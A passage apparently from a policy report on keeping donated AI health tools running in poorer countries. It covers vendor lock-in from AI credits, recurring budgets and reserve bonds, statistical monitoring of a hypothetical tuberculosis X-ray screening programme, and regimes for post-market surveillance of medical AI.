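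The partnership between Anthropic and the foundation covers health, education and farming, and some of it is for the United States. According to George, Anthropic's half consists of technical support and Claude credits, which pay for use of the model, while the foundation provides grants and expertise. A ministry could not use Anthropic's half to pay a data officer or hire a different supplier.

In February 2026, Anthropic agreed to support the Rwandan health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths, and to give government programmers Claude Code, training and credits. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the agreement as a framework for fitting this support to national priorities. The partners had not shared the details when Harris asked about them for *Is Anthropic building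 Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?* (2026), and Anthropic did not respond before publication. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the full text covers Anthropic's exit.

### The charge that free credits create dependence

George compares these programmes to tied aid, in which a donor country requires the recipient to spend the money on the donor's own goods. By one estimate from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, tying can raise a project's cost by 15% to 30%. George argues that AI credits can have a similar effect, although they do not oblige anyone to keep buying. While the service is free, programmers learn one company's tools, and clinics arrange their records and daily work around them. When the credits run out, switching suppliers means retraining staff, rewriting software and testing everything again.

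The cost of changing suppliers can keep a ministry with an expensive one even when no contract requires it to stay. Suppose the current supplier charges $30,000 a year more than a rival, but switching would cost $100,000. Switching would pay for itself in just over three years, but a ministry that plans one year at a time would probably stay and pay the higher price.

Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance told Harris that the Rwandan announcement was about adoption rather than building local capacity, and called it "a nice way to put market capture". Alayande also saw training Rwanda's public programmers on one company's tools as a kind of lock-in. Sofi (2026) points out in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government* that the agreement is not legally binding, although dependence on it may be hard to undo. It is then unclear who is accountable if the supplier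 retires the model or changes its prices.

The partners' main answer is to release much of the work for anyone to use. Janet Zhou, a director at the Gates Foundation, told Dastin of Reuters that this focus came partly from governments' fears about "proprietary lock-in and sovereignty". The planned public goods include datasets in African languages and tests of how well AI systems perform health tasks. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic said the company was investing in training so that Rwandans could use AI "safely and independently". The Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026) lists stronger local capacity among the things that make progress last.

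Others defend the Rwandan agreement on different grounds. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Harris that access to the latest models could help African countries avoid falling further behind. Even Sofi thinks Rwanda took a calculated risk and will probably benefit. A country that waits for a perfect exit clause may go without useful tools.

Public datasets and tests partly address this criticism, because a ministry can use them to judge a rival model and the rival's developer can use them to improve it. But a health service would still have to pay for the system after the credits end, and switching would still mean rewriting software built around one supplier. The criticism remains a prediction, though, because all three partnerships began in 2026 and no health service has yet reached the end of one and tried to leave.

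A ministry can limit the risk before it accepts credits. Sofi calls for standard terms on model retirement and prices, public disclosure, and some outside review before public institutions rely on commercial AI for essential work. A ministry could ask for a maximum price for the two years after the credits end and a year's notice before the model it uses is retired. It could also ask for part of the gift in cash, to pay for its own staff. The same applies to cloud credits, which Whitehead says Amazon Web Services is offering to non-profits, government agencies and research institutions.

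### A budget for the year after the grant

Grants often pay for a pilot but not for the work needed to keep it going. According to Nkosi, a briefing by Living Goods, a charity that supports community health workers, lists links to other systems, cloud services, maintenance, user support, training and oversight as requirements for lasting use. All of these are recurring costs, so they belong in the ministry's recurrent budget, which covers ordinary yearly costs such as salaries, rather than in a budget that ends with the project.

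The table estimates one year of running costs for the tuberculosis programme, which covers 25 clinics and 100,000 X-rays. The first two prices come from Tanzania's text-message systems. The others are assumptions that a ministry would replace with written quotes and its own pay scales.

| Cost | Calculation | Dollars a year | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared servers and software upkeep | One national system | 60,000 | Global Fund audit's figure for ILS Gateway |
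| Clinic connections | 25 clinics × $10 × 12 months | 3,000 | Running cost per facility of SMS for Life |
| Software licence | 100,000 X-rays × $0.50 | 50,000 | Assumed |
| Data officer | One salary | 12,000 | Assumed |
| Accuracy checks | 1,000 extra sputum tests × $10 | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Training for new staff | 25 clinics × $200 | 5,000 | Assumed |
| Total | | 140,000 | |

The total is $1.40 per X-ray. The real cost would probably be higher, for connections in particular. The Tanzanian prices are at least ten years old and come from systems that sent short texts, but X-rays are large files.

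The table leaves out the largest expense, a sputum test for each of the 21,400 people the software flags every year. At $10 each, the tests cost $214,000 a year, far more than the system itself. If the same grant pays for the tests, the ministry has to replace that money too. Otherwise, the software will keep flagging people whom the laboratory cannot afford to test.

Credits can make the system look cheaper to run than it is. If the developer waived the licence fee for three years, the ministry would pay $90,000 a year, then $140,000 in the fourth. The budget should show every donated service at its full price from the first year.

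The ministry could also take over the cost in steps, paying 10% ($14,000) in the first year, 40% ($56,000) in the second, 70% ($98,000) in the third and the full $140,000 after that. Tanzania's ministry was due to take over SMS for Life all at once. With a stepped handover, if the ministry missed the first payment, everyone would have two years' warning before the grant ended.

### Reserves, regional funds and clean-up bonds

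The tuberculosis programme needs a reserve to cover the six months that a withdrawal takes. At the costs above, the reserve would be $70,000, which would add about a sixth to the $420,000 cost of running the system for three years.

The foundation should pay the full reserve before the system is used on any patient. If it paid $2,500 a month instead, the reserve would not be complete until month 28. If it then withdrew without warning in month 14, the reserve would hold $35,000, enough for only three months. An independent trustee or bank should hold the money, because a freeze like the American one of 2025 could also block a reserve in the donor's own account. The agreement should allow the money to be used only for running or withdrawing the system, so that the ministry does not spend it on something more urgent.

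A shared regional fund would spread some of the costs. Suppose ten countries use the same X-ray software and each would otherwise pay $60,000 a year for servers and upkeep. If one joint team could do the work for $200,000 a year, each country would pay $20,000. The team could also develop knowledge that no single ministry could afford to keep alone. But countries may pay late or disagree about which repairs come first, and the fund needs a rule for members that stop paying.

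Buying together can also give countries bargaining power. Vota (2026), in *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not*, argues that a single country has no leverage over a giant cloud company, but twenty negotiating together do. They could use it to get longer notice periods as well as lower prices. The risk is that all twenty choose the same supplier and lose their service on the same day. African governments are already discussing a much larger fund, the proposed $60 billion Africa AI Fund that Sofi mentions, but a fund for building new AI would not necessarily pay for the upkeep of old systems.

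Mining offers another model. In many countries, a mining company must post a bond or other financial guarantee before it starts to dig. If the company restores the land, it gets the money back or the guarantee ends. If it goes bankrupt or abandons the site, the government uses the money for the clean-up. This gives the company a reason to restore the land, and gives the public some protection if it doesn't.

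For the tuberculosis programme, the foundation could post the $70,000 as a bond. It would get the money back once the ministry had passed the rehearsal and had the running costs in its approved budget, or once the clinics had safely withdrawn the system. An independent body should decide when either condition has been met, because the ministry would have a reason to keep the money and the foundation would have a reason to declare success early.

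Mining bonds also have known weaknesses. A bond is too small if the regulator underestimates the cost of the clean-up, and a company's unsecured promise to pay is worth little after the company goes bankrupt. A similar rule for AI could shut out universities and small developers that cannot set aside $70,000 for three years. The funder could post the bond for them, or an insurer could guarantee it for a yearly fee.

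Large funders could afford this. The Gates Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, about 40% of it on health care, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Five per cent of the health share would be $20 million, enough to fund six-month reserves for about 285 programmes the size of this one.

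## Monitoring performance with a small team and little data

The tuberculosis programme's budget pays for one data officer and 1,000 extra sputum tests a year. With these, the programme can detect a server failure within a day but could take years to notice a moderate fall in the software's sensitivity. A small team should therefore run cheap checks often and save its laboratory tests for faults those checks cannot find.

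*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track drift and system stability, and the organisations that adopt a product to check that it is safe in their own clinical work. After a handover, the adopting organisation has both jobs. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of published methods, found little guidance on how to carry out this monitoring in practice.

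A deployer can ask five questions, starting with the cheapest to answer:

1. Is the system running, and do staff use it?
2. Have its inputs changed?
3. Has the share of cases it flags changed?
4. Does it still give the right answers on a fixed set of known cases?
5. Do its answers on fresh cases agree with a reference standard?

### Use and inputs

The data officer checks whether the system is running by comparing the number of patients who should have had an AI-read X-ray with the number of results the software returned. The gap can be large. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinic for people with advanced HIV disease in Maputo, Mozambique, where the software read X-rays for only 238 of 487 new patients (49%). The others had no X-ray, or the software did not process it.

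The deployer should also count how many flagged people get the next test. *Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* (Innes, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) reports on the use of X-ray software in Vietnamese district health facilities from April to December 2022. Physicians also read all 24,945 X-rays and could ignore the software. In the last three months, 57% of the people the software flagged had no sputum test. Neither count shows whether the software's answers are right.

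The data officer compares this month's input data with data from the period when the software passed its local test, using figures such as patients' ages, the share with HIV, the number of images from each X-ray machine, and the share of records with missing information. A sudden change is worth investigating because several causes of drift start in the inputs. But the change may be harmless, and a new guideline can make a model wrong without changing its inputs. Comparing many figures also produces false alarms. With 20 unrelated figures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, about one will look abnormal every month by chance.

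These checks are much easier with a log that has one line per use of the system, giving the date, clinic, machine, software version, score and later test result. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes one such log, MedLog. In New York, 2.9 million records showed that performance got worse during severe weather, which tests before deployment had not revealed. In Bern, predictions of circulatory and respiratory failure were less accurate for female patients, a difference that an overall average can hide.

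### The share of cases flagged

Without knowing the correct answers, a team can still track the share of cases that the software flags, and doing so costs almost nothing. Guan and colleagues call this kind of check unsupervised monitoring.

The tuberculosis programme is invented, but its arithmetic shows what the check can and cannot find. The clinics take about 2,000 X-rays a week. At the starting figures of 2% prevalence, 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the expected share flagged is:

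0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.018 + 0.196 = 0.214, or 21.4%

The actual share will vary from week to week by chance. The standard error measures this variation. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the expected share and n is the number of X-rays:

√(0.214 × 0.786 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0092, or 0.92 percentage points

A common rule is to raise an alarm when a figure is more than three standard errors from its expected value. Here the limits are about 18.6% and 24.2%, or 373 and 483 flagged people a week. If nothing has changed, the share will cross one of them by chance about once every seven years.

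Now suppose sensitivity falls to 80%. The share flagged becomes 0.016 + 0.196 = 0.212, or 21.2%. The software flags 424 people a week instead of 428, a difference too small to tell from chance, but it misses eight people with tuberculosis a week instead of four. The check fails because 49 in every 50 people X-rayed do not have the disease, so the share flagged depends almost entirely on specificity. If specificity fell to 75% instead, the share flagged would rise to 26.3% and almost certainly set off the alarm in the first week.

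*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for British hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the AI's recall rate. The AI then flagged nearly half of all examinations until staff set a new cut-off score for the upgraded version.

National figures can hide a fault in one clinic. Each of the programme's 25 clinics takes about 80 X-rays a week. If the share flagged in one clinic doubled to 42.8%, the national share would rise only to 22.3%. That clinic's limits are 7.6% and 35.2%, so a separate chart would probably show the fault in the first week. But separate charts would produce three or four false alarms a year across the 25 clinics.

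The share of X-rays flagged is more informative when compared with the share of sputum tests that are positive for tuberculosis. *An Effective Health System Approach to End TB* reports that in 2021, readers in the Vietnamese province of Tien Giang marked 39% of X-rays as suspicious, but only 3% of sputum tests were positive. In 2022, when AI software read each X-ray first and radiologists read only those it flagged, 17% of X-rays were marked as suspicious and 9% of sputum tests were positive.

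The number of confirmed cases is a better clue to falling sensitivity, but it also drops when prevalence falls. The invented programme finds about 450 cases a quarter. If sensitivity fell to 80%, it would find 400, a drop that chance would rarely produce. But the programme would find about as few if the software had no fault and prevalence fell from 2% to 1.8%, and lowering prevalence is one of its aims.

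*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening project in Manila that used easily collected figures like these. The laboratory could test 30 people a day and the project X-rayed up to 87, so the software could flag at most about 35% of them. The team began with a cut-off score of 25 out of 100. Two weeks later the software was flagging 37.5%, so the team raised the cut-off to 28. After eight months they raised it to 32, because few people who scored between 28 and 31 had tuberculosis. They calculated that a cut-off of 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of the 340 cases found so far.

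After each such change, the team needs to recalculate the expected share. The team also loses information, because people just below the new cut-off no longer get a sputum test unless they have symptoms.

### A fixed set of known cases

The data officer can also run the software on stored X-rays whose diagnoses the laboratory has confirmed, perhaps 100 with tuberculosis and 100 without. If nobody has changed the software, it should give each image exactly the same score as last time, so any difference is reason to raise an alarm without statistical analysis.

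This is a good way to find unannounced changes. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that measures lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. The old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up.

But an unchanged model will always pass this check, even as patients, machines and guidelines change, because the stored images stay the same. The ward warning system in Kopanitsa's study would have passed such a check every month even as its risk estimates became less accurate. The check also cannot reveal a faulty detector in the clinic's X-ray machine, because stored images bypass the machine.

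### How many fresh cases it takes

Only fresh cases with trustworthy answers can show how accurate the software is now. Suppose the programme wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the fall is real. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. The number of confirmed tuberculosis cases needed is approximately:

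n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution, or bell curve, and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With the programme's numbers:

n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1]² = 8.30² ≈ 69

All 69 people must actually have tuberculosis, so at a prevalence of 2% the programme would have to test about 69 ÷ 0.02 = 3,450 randomly chosen people, whether or not the software flagged them. It would then raise an alarm if the software had missed 12 or more of the 69. The formula is slightly optimistic, as an exact calculation for this rule gives a 4% risk of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the fall.

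The laboratory already tests everyone the software flags, so about 740 of the 3,450 tests would happen anyway. The other 2,700 would cost $27,000, but the budget for extra tests is $10,000 a year, enough for 1,000. The programme would therefore need nearly three years, during which the less sensitive software would miss over 500 more people than before. Ten programmes using the same software could collect enough cases in about three months by pooling their results, though the combined figure might hide a failure in one country.

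### Cheaper samples and their biases

Testing only the people the software flags costs nothing extra, but it cannot measure the software's sensitivity. Every confirmed case would be one that the software had flagged, so its sensitivity would appear to be 100% even if it missed half of all cases. This is verification bias, which arises when the software's result influences who gets the confirmatory test.

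Innes and colleagues put "pseudo" in front of their accuracy figures for this reason. Over nine months in Vietnam, pseudo-sensitivity rose from 96.0% to 98.5%, and pseudo-specificity fell from 61.0% to 37.5%. Over the same period, the share of sputum tests done on people whom the software had cleared fell from 55% to 30%. With fewer correctly cleared people in the sample, pseudo-specificity would fall even if the software worked as well as before. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97% in Manila, but only among people who scored above the cut-off, so these figures don't measure how many cases the software missed among everyone screened.

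A team can find more missed cases per test by testing the cleared people who seem most likely to be ill, such as those who scored just below the cut-off. However, this can overlook ill people whom the software scores far below the cut-off. In Maputo, the software missed 58 of the 116 patients whom clinicians diagnosed with tuberculosis. It rated 43 of the 58 X-rays as normal and the other 15 as abnormal but not suggestive of tuberculosis, so a sample from just below the cut-off could have overlooked about three-quarters of the missed cases. Tuberculosis is often hard to see on the X-rays of people with advanced HIV disease, and the software may do better in other patients. Most of the diagnoses had no laboratory confirmation, so some may have been wrong.

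Another option is to test only the cleared people who have symptoms, but this misses people who have tuberculosis and feel well. Carnimeo and colleagues cite a national survey in the Philippines in which 26% of people with tuberculosis had no symptoms.

The World Health Organization describes having a human reader check every X-ray the software marks as abnormal and a sample, for example 10%, of those it marks as normal. In the invented programme, that 10% would be about 157 X-rays a week. A radiologist at the teaching hospital could read them remotely, and only people with suspicious X-rays would need a sputum test. This saves laboratory tests, but radiologists also miss cases, and one who knows the software's result may simply agree with it.

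The programme can use several of these methods if it keeps the results separate. A targeted sample finds ill people sooner, but the team needs a random sample to estimate fairly how many ill people the software misses, unless it knows each person's chance of selection and corrects for it.

### The radiologists' audit

Hospitals with radiologists can compare the software's answers with the reports those radiologists already write. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends monitoring "three Ps": people (whether staff use the AI as intended), process (whether it reads all the relevant images and returns results promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate). Each department should name a person responsible for monitoring and base the frequency of audits on the risk to patients.

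The guidance includes an example audit for pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. The hospital first audits the software in shadow mode, with its results hidden from clinicians, and repeats the audit once clinicians can see them.

In the simple version, staff review every X-ray the software flagged over a set period and calculate the share of flags that were correct. They also check whether emergency doctors had recognised the pneumothorax before the radiologist's report arrived. This audit cannot find cases the software missed because it covers only flagged X-rays.

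In the fuller version, a computer searches the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares them with the software's answers. An expert examines the disagreements. Staff can then calculate:

- Sensitivity: cases the software correctly flagged ÷ all cases of pneumothorax
- Specificity: people it correctly cleared ÷ everyone without pneumothorax
- Enhanced detection rate: cases the software found but the original report missed ÷ all confirmed cases

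If radiologists reported 45 cases while the software ran in shadow mode, and the software correctly found five more, the enhanced detection rate would be 5 ÷ 50, or 10%. But if both the radiologists and the software missed a case, the audit would count that person as healthy.

In the guidance's example of an alarm, disagreement between the AI and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, and the department might respond by reviewing the affected cases and watching all pneumothorax results more closely. In audits of 100 cases each, that would be a rise from three disagreements to eight, which could be chance, but in audits of 500 it would be a rise from 15 to 40, which almost certainly would not be. The College thinks that simplified manual reviews can provide equivalent assurance on a smaller scale. This seems too hopeful for rare misses, since a small sample may contain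 none.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a way to automate much of this work. Coombs and colleagues used a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compare them with an imaging model's predictions. Hospital staff could then inspect the disagreements. The language model can also misread a report, so someone has to check a sample of the diagnoses it extracts.

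If there are no reports, a hospital can compare the software's results with those of other software. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes using a group of models to assess how uncertain another model's findings of brain bleeds are. This warns clinicians while they are still treating the patient. But models trained on similar images may make the same mistakes, and a small clinic may be unable to run several models.

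### When treatment makes a good model look bad

A sputum test can show whether software was right that a patient has tuberculosis, but predictions of future illness are harder to check because staff may act on a warning and prevent the illness. Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without extra treatment, and the software flags 90 of them. Staff treat those 90 early, and 60 of them stay well. Only 40 patients now deteriorate, 30 of whom the software had flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 75% when it is 90%. The 60 patients whom treatment helped look like false alarms. If staff started ignoring the warnings, more patients would deteriorate and the software would look more accurate.

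*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a hospital could avoid this problem by monitoring only untreated patients. The algorithm's overall accuracy on these patients is misleading because most of them had a low predicted risk. But the hospital can compare untreated patients who had the same predicted risk, for example by checking whether those with a 20% risk deteriorated as often this year as last year.

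This comparison is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to how they would have fared without treatment. It can also work if that decision biases the results by a constant amount. It becomes useless if staff treat nearly everyone with a high score, because too few untreated high-risk patients remain.

Feng and colleagues tested a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart on a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart adds up small departures from the expected result and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit, which happened during the COVID-19 pandemic.

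A more direct method is a hold-out set, a group of patients whom staff treat without the model's predictions. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that developers need data from such a group to update a model safely, because otherwise the new model learns from outcomes that the old one influenced. But if the model works, patients in the hold-out set don't benefit from it.

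*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) raises the view that monitoring should also minimise patients' exposure to a faulty model. A quick, rough check may then be better than a precise one that takes years. A small hospital could record which treatment followed each warning, and ask a clinician to read the notes of 20 flagged patients a month and judge whether each was already getting worse at the time of the warning, a fact that later treatment cannot change.

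### The case for formal statistical tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring in most hospitals is too sporadic, and that hospitals should use statistical tests with error rates they state in advance. They would first test whether the data have changed, then whether performance has. The performance test raises an alarm if there is strong evidence that:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

M₀ is the model's performance before deployment, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. Another version tests whether performance has dropped below a fixed minimum. Separating the tests is useful because a change in patients alone is not a reason to stop using a model. Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether errors have become concentrated in particular groups of patients, which can happen even if average accuracy stays the same.

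An alternative is to let the model keep learning from new patients. It could adapt quickly, but it would need frequent correct answers to learn from, and constant changes would make it hard to trace which version made an error.

The best reason to adopt their approach is that it makes a team work out, before collecting any data, whether its sample could detect the failure it is worried about. They acknowledge that correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, and that tests on many variables at once need larger samples. Their framework does not cover language models.

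For a small programme, the absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the software still works well. With 20 confirmed tuberculosis cases, an alarm set at five misses would fail to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% about 63% of the time. The programme could instead treat the software as unproven until a test shows that its sensitivity is above 80%, which would take about 83 confirmed cases if the true figure is 90%.

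Repeated tests make false alarms more likely. A programme that tests once a quarter, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in three years. The first alarm should usually lead to more testing, not an immediate shutdown.

### Auditing free-text answers

Good answers to a nurse's question can be worded in many ways, so an auditor cannot simply check a language model's reply against an answer key. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, describe how clinicians can check such text against written criteria. For a patient with chest pain, one criterion might be whether the notes include advice to seek emergency care if the pain returns.

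Because clinicians cannot read everything, many organisations use a second language model as a judge. Judges are good at detecting added or altered facts but poor at detecting missing ones. In one experiment that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In another, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A judge's verdicts also depend on its instruction, and researchers who changed only the instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

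A high agreement rate can hide these failures. If five of 100 notes are unsafe and the judge passes all 100, it agrees with clinicians on 95% of the notes but finds none of the unsafe ones.

A small team can audit a language model each month in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of answers, including ones that the judge passed and nobody complained about.
2. Ask two clinicians to assess each answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. When three urologists assessed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations, they often disagreed on which warnings were meaningful.
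3. Check each essential fact on its own, because readers and judges can easily overlook an omission in fluent text.
4. Review a separate sample on dangerous subjects, such as medicine doses in pregnancy.
5. Put a fixed set of questions to the model several times each, since its wording can vary between runs, and compare the answers with last month's.

The random sample has to be reasonably large. If clinicians find no dangerous answers among 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because even at that rate about 5% of such samples would contain none (0.97¹⁰⁰). A service that gives 1,000 answers a day could be giving 30 dangerous ones. Complaints are not enough to find them, because patients may not know that the advice was wrong. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) also warns against relying only on complaints and after-the-fact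 audits.

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest using a CUSUM chart to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge, though they say their recommendations still need testing. Suppose clinicians review 100 answers a month and normally disagree with the judge on three, and eight disagreements would be unacceptable. Each month, the team adds the number of disagreements to a running total and subtracts 5.5, the midpoint between three and eight. If the result is negative, the team resets the total to zero. With 4, 7, 7 and 8 disagreements in four months, the total would be 0, 1.5, 3 and 5.5. An alarm set at 5 would go off in the fourth month, although no single month was more than three standard errors above normal. The team would then need to investigate, because the cause could be a change in the judge, the model or the patients.

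### A quarterly routine and written alarm thresholds

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care, an American hospital system. Each plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and how. A plan for the tuberculosis programme could fit on one page.

| Check | How often | Alarm threshold | Action |
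|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a valid result | Daily | None from a clinic for one working day, or under 90% in a week | Data officer phones the clinic that day |
| Flagged people who have a sputum test | Monthly | Under 80% | Programme manager finds out why |
| Inputs | Monthly | A new machine or software version, or twice the usual share of missing data | Data officer runs the known cases and checks that clinic's share flagged |
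| Share flagged | Weekly | Outside 18.6%–24.2% nationally, or 7.6%–35.2% in one clinic | Data officer checks the machine, cut-off score and mix of patients |
| 200 known cases | Monthly | Any changed score without an announced update | Programme manager suspends the changed version until the laboratory has tested it |
| Random sputum tests of cleared people | 250 a quarter | Three or more with tuberculosis in a quarter, or six or more in a year | Laboratory tests 500 more within a month; programme manager then decides whether to suspend use |

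The limits for the share flagged and for the random tests follow from the programme's numbers. The other limits are judgements that a real programme would adjust after a few months.

For the random tests, a computer should select about one cleared person in 79 before they go home. If staff choose, they may pick people who look ill or who can easily produce a sample. The data officer should also record how many people refuse, since those who agree may differ from those who don't.

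At a sensitivity of 90%, 250 tests of cleared people would find 0.6 cases on average. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the quarterly threshold would detect the drop only about one time in seven, and the yearly threshold about 40% of the time. If it fell to 50%, the quarterly threshold would detect the drop about 60% of the time and the yearly one almost always. The programme can detect a large fall, but would need pooled results or a larger budget to detect a moderate one reliably.

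The data officer, the laboratory's quality officer and a clinician should meet once a quarter to review the results and every case the software is known to have missed. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) notes that overall monitoring figures rarely explain why a particular failure occurred. For each missed case, the group should look at the image, the score, the software version and what the nurse did next. Five misses from the same X-ray machine, for example, would suggest a different repair than five misses among people with HIV.

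The programme should agree on the thresholds before the software reads any patient's X-ray. Any later change should require a written reason and the laboratory's consent, so that a manager who wants to keep the software cannot raise a threshold after the results have crossed it.

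## Choosing a model of post-market surveillance

The tuberculosis programme's quarterly review can show its own managers that the software is missing patients. But a clinic in the next country may use the same software and have no data officer, and the review does nothing to warn it. Post-market surveillance is meant to carry such findings from the place where someone notices harm to everyone who can act on them. There are five main ways to organise it:

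- The manufacturer watches its own product and reports harm to the authorities.
- Clinicians and patients report harm to a national regulator.
- Analysts search routine health records for signs of harm, without waiting for a report.
- Each hospital or ministry monitors the systems it uses.
- Several hospitals or countries pool their results, for example in a registry.

All five can work while the developer is in business. To see which would work afterwards, suppose one of the programme's clinics gets a new X-ray detector in March. Its images look slightly different, so the software gives them lower scores and clears some people it would once have flagged. In April the software clears a woman who has tuberculosis. She returns in June, coughing blood, and a sputum test is positive. The remedy is a lower cut-off score for that machine or a new version of the software, and until one is in place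 the clinic needs another way to read its X-rays. Somebody has to notice the problem and report it to someone who can investigate, and somebody needs the power to order the change.

### Surveillance by the manufacturer

European, British and American rules make the manufacturer, normally the developer, responsible for most post-market surveillance. This model has the shortest path from a complaint to a repair. In the example, the nurse sees that the software cleared the woman in April and phones the company. The company's safety staff report a serious incident to the authorities. Its engineers compare images from the old and new detectors, and the company sends a correction to every clinic with the new detector. If the company refuses to act, the authorities can restrict or withdraw the product.

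The manufacturer still depends on hospitals, because only they learn whether a patient turned out to be ill. DI Europe's *AI after deployment* reports that Hugh Harvey, who runs the British company Hardian Health, warned at a radiology congress in 2026 that a manufacturer that does not collect this information risks losing its CE mark, which allows it to sell the product in Europe. At the same session, Sarah Herber of the University Medical Center Mainz presented a comparison of three commercial tools on 152 patients with lung nodules. The tools found most of the nodules but differed widely in how well they recognised cancer. In some small subgroups, the false negative rate was 70% to 100%. The comparison suggests that a product can pass its tests before sale and still do badly in a particular hospital, but it does not show whether the manufacturers already knew about the problem.

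The EU's AI Act also requires developers to monitor their systems according to a written plan (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73). Much of the detail is still missing. The July 2026 amendments to the Act give the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

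The European Commission has opened a consultation on draft guidance for reporting serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Under the draft, a hospital that identifies a serious incident should tell the developer within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). If the developer does not answer within another 24 hours, its duties pass to the hospital, and the authorities have seven days to act once they receive a report (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked 30*). Until the authorities know about the incident, nobody may alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A hospital that inherits these duties should therefore save the image, the score, the settings and the software version before it changes a cut-off. It can suspend use at once because doing so does not alter the system.

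However, most injuries to patients would not be reported through this channel. For medical devices, the draft limits AI Act reports to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and leaves other incidents to device law. The missed tuberculosis case would fall under device law, though the AI Act might also apply if the software missed far more cases in women than in men.

Britain introduced new post-market surveillance requirements for medical devices in June 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) reports that the government then published a draft of broader device rules, closer to the EU's, and expected to adopt them in December 2026.

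In the United States, device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, normally within 30 days, or within five if they must act urgently to protect the public. Importers and health facilities such as hospitals also have reporting duties. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a manufacturer to study a product already on sale, but only in certain circumstances. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA encouraged makers of AI devices to submit monitoring plans but did not generally require them. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a US think-tank paper, attributes this partly to a shortage of staff and partly to the need for local data, which a central agency lacks. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how it should measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

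Surveillance by the manufacturer is the fastest model while the developer is active, but it is also the first to fail when the developer leaves. If the developer has closed, a nurse who calls it about a problem gets no answer. The authorities can order the hospital to stop using the software, but they cannot make a bankrupt company repair it. A developer that has merely dropped the product still has its legal duties, but it has little to fear from losing the CE mark on a product it no longer sells.

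### Reporting to a national regulator

Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. It let doctors, and later patients, report suspected side effects directly to the regulator. The scheme now also covers medical devices. In the example, the nurse would send a report to the regulator, whose staff would look for similar reports and ask the company for an explanation. They could then warn every hospital or order the product off the market.

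Reports on this path bypass the developer, so they still reach the regulator if the developer is bankrupt or unknown. Investigating them is harder, because the regulator may not have the code or the original test data. The likely result is a warning or a halt rather than a repair, but either would still greatly help other clinics that use the same detector.

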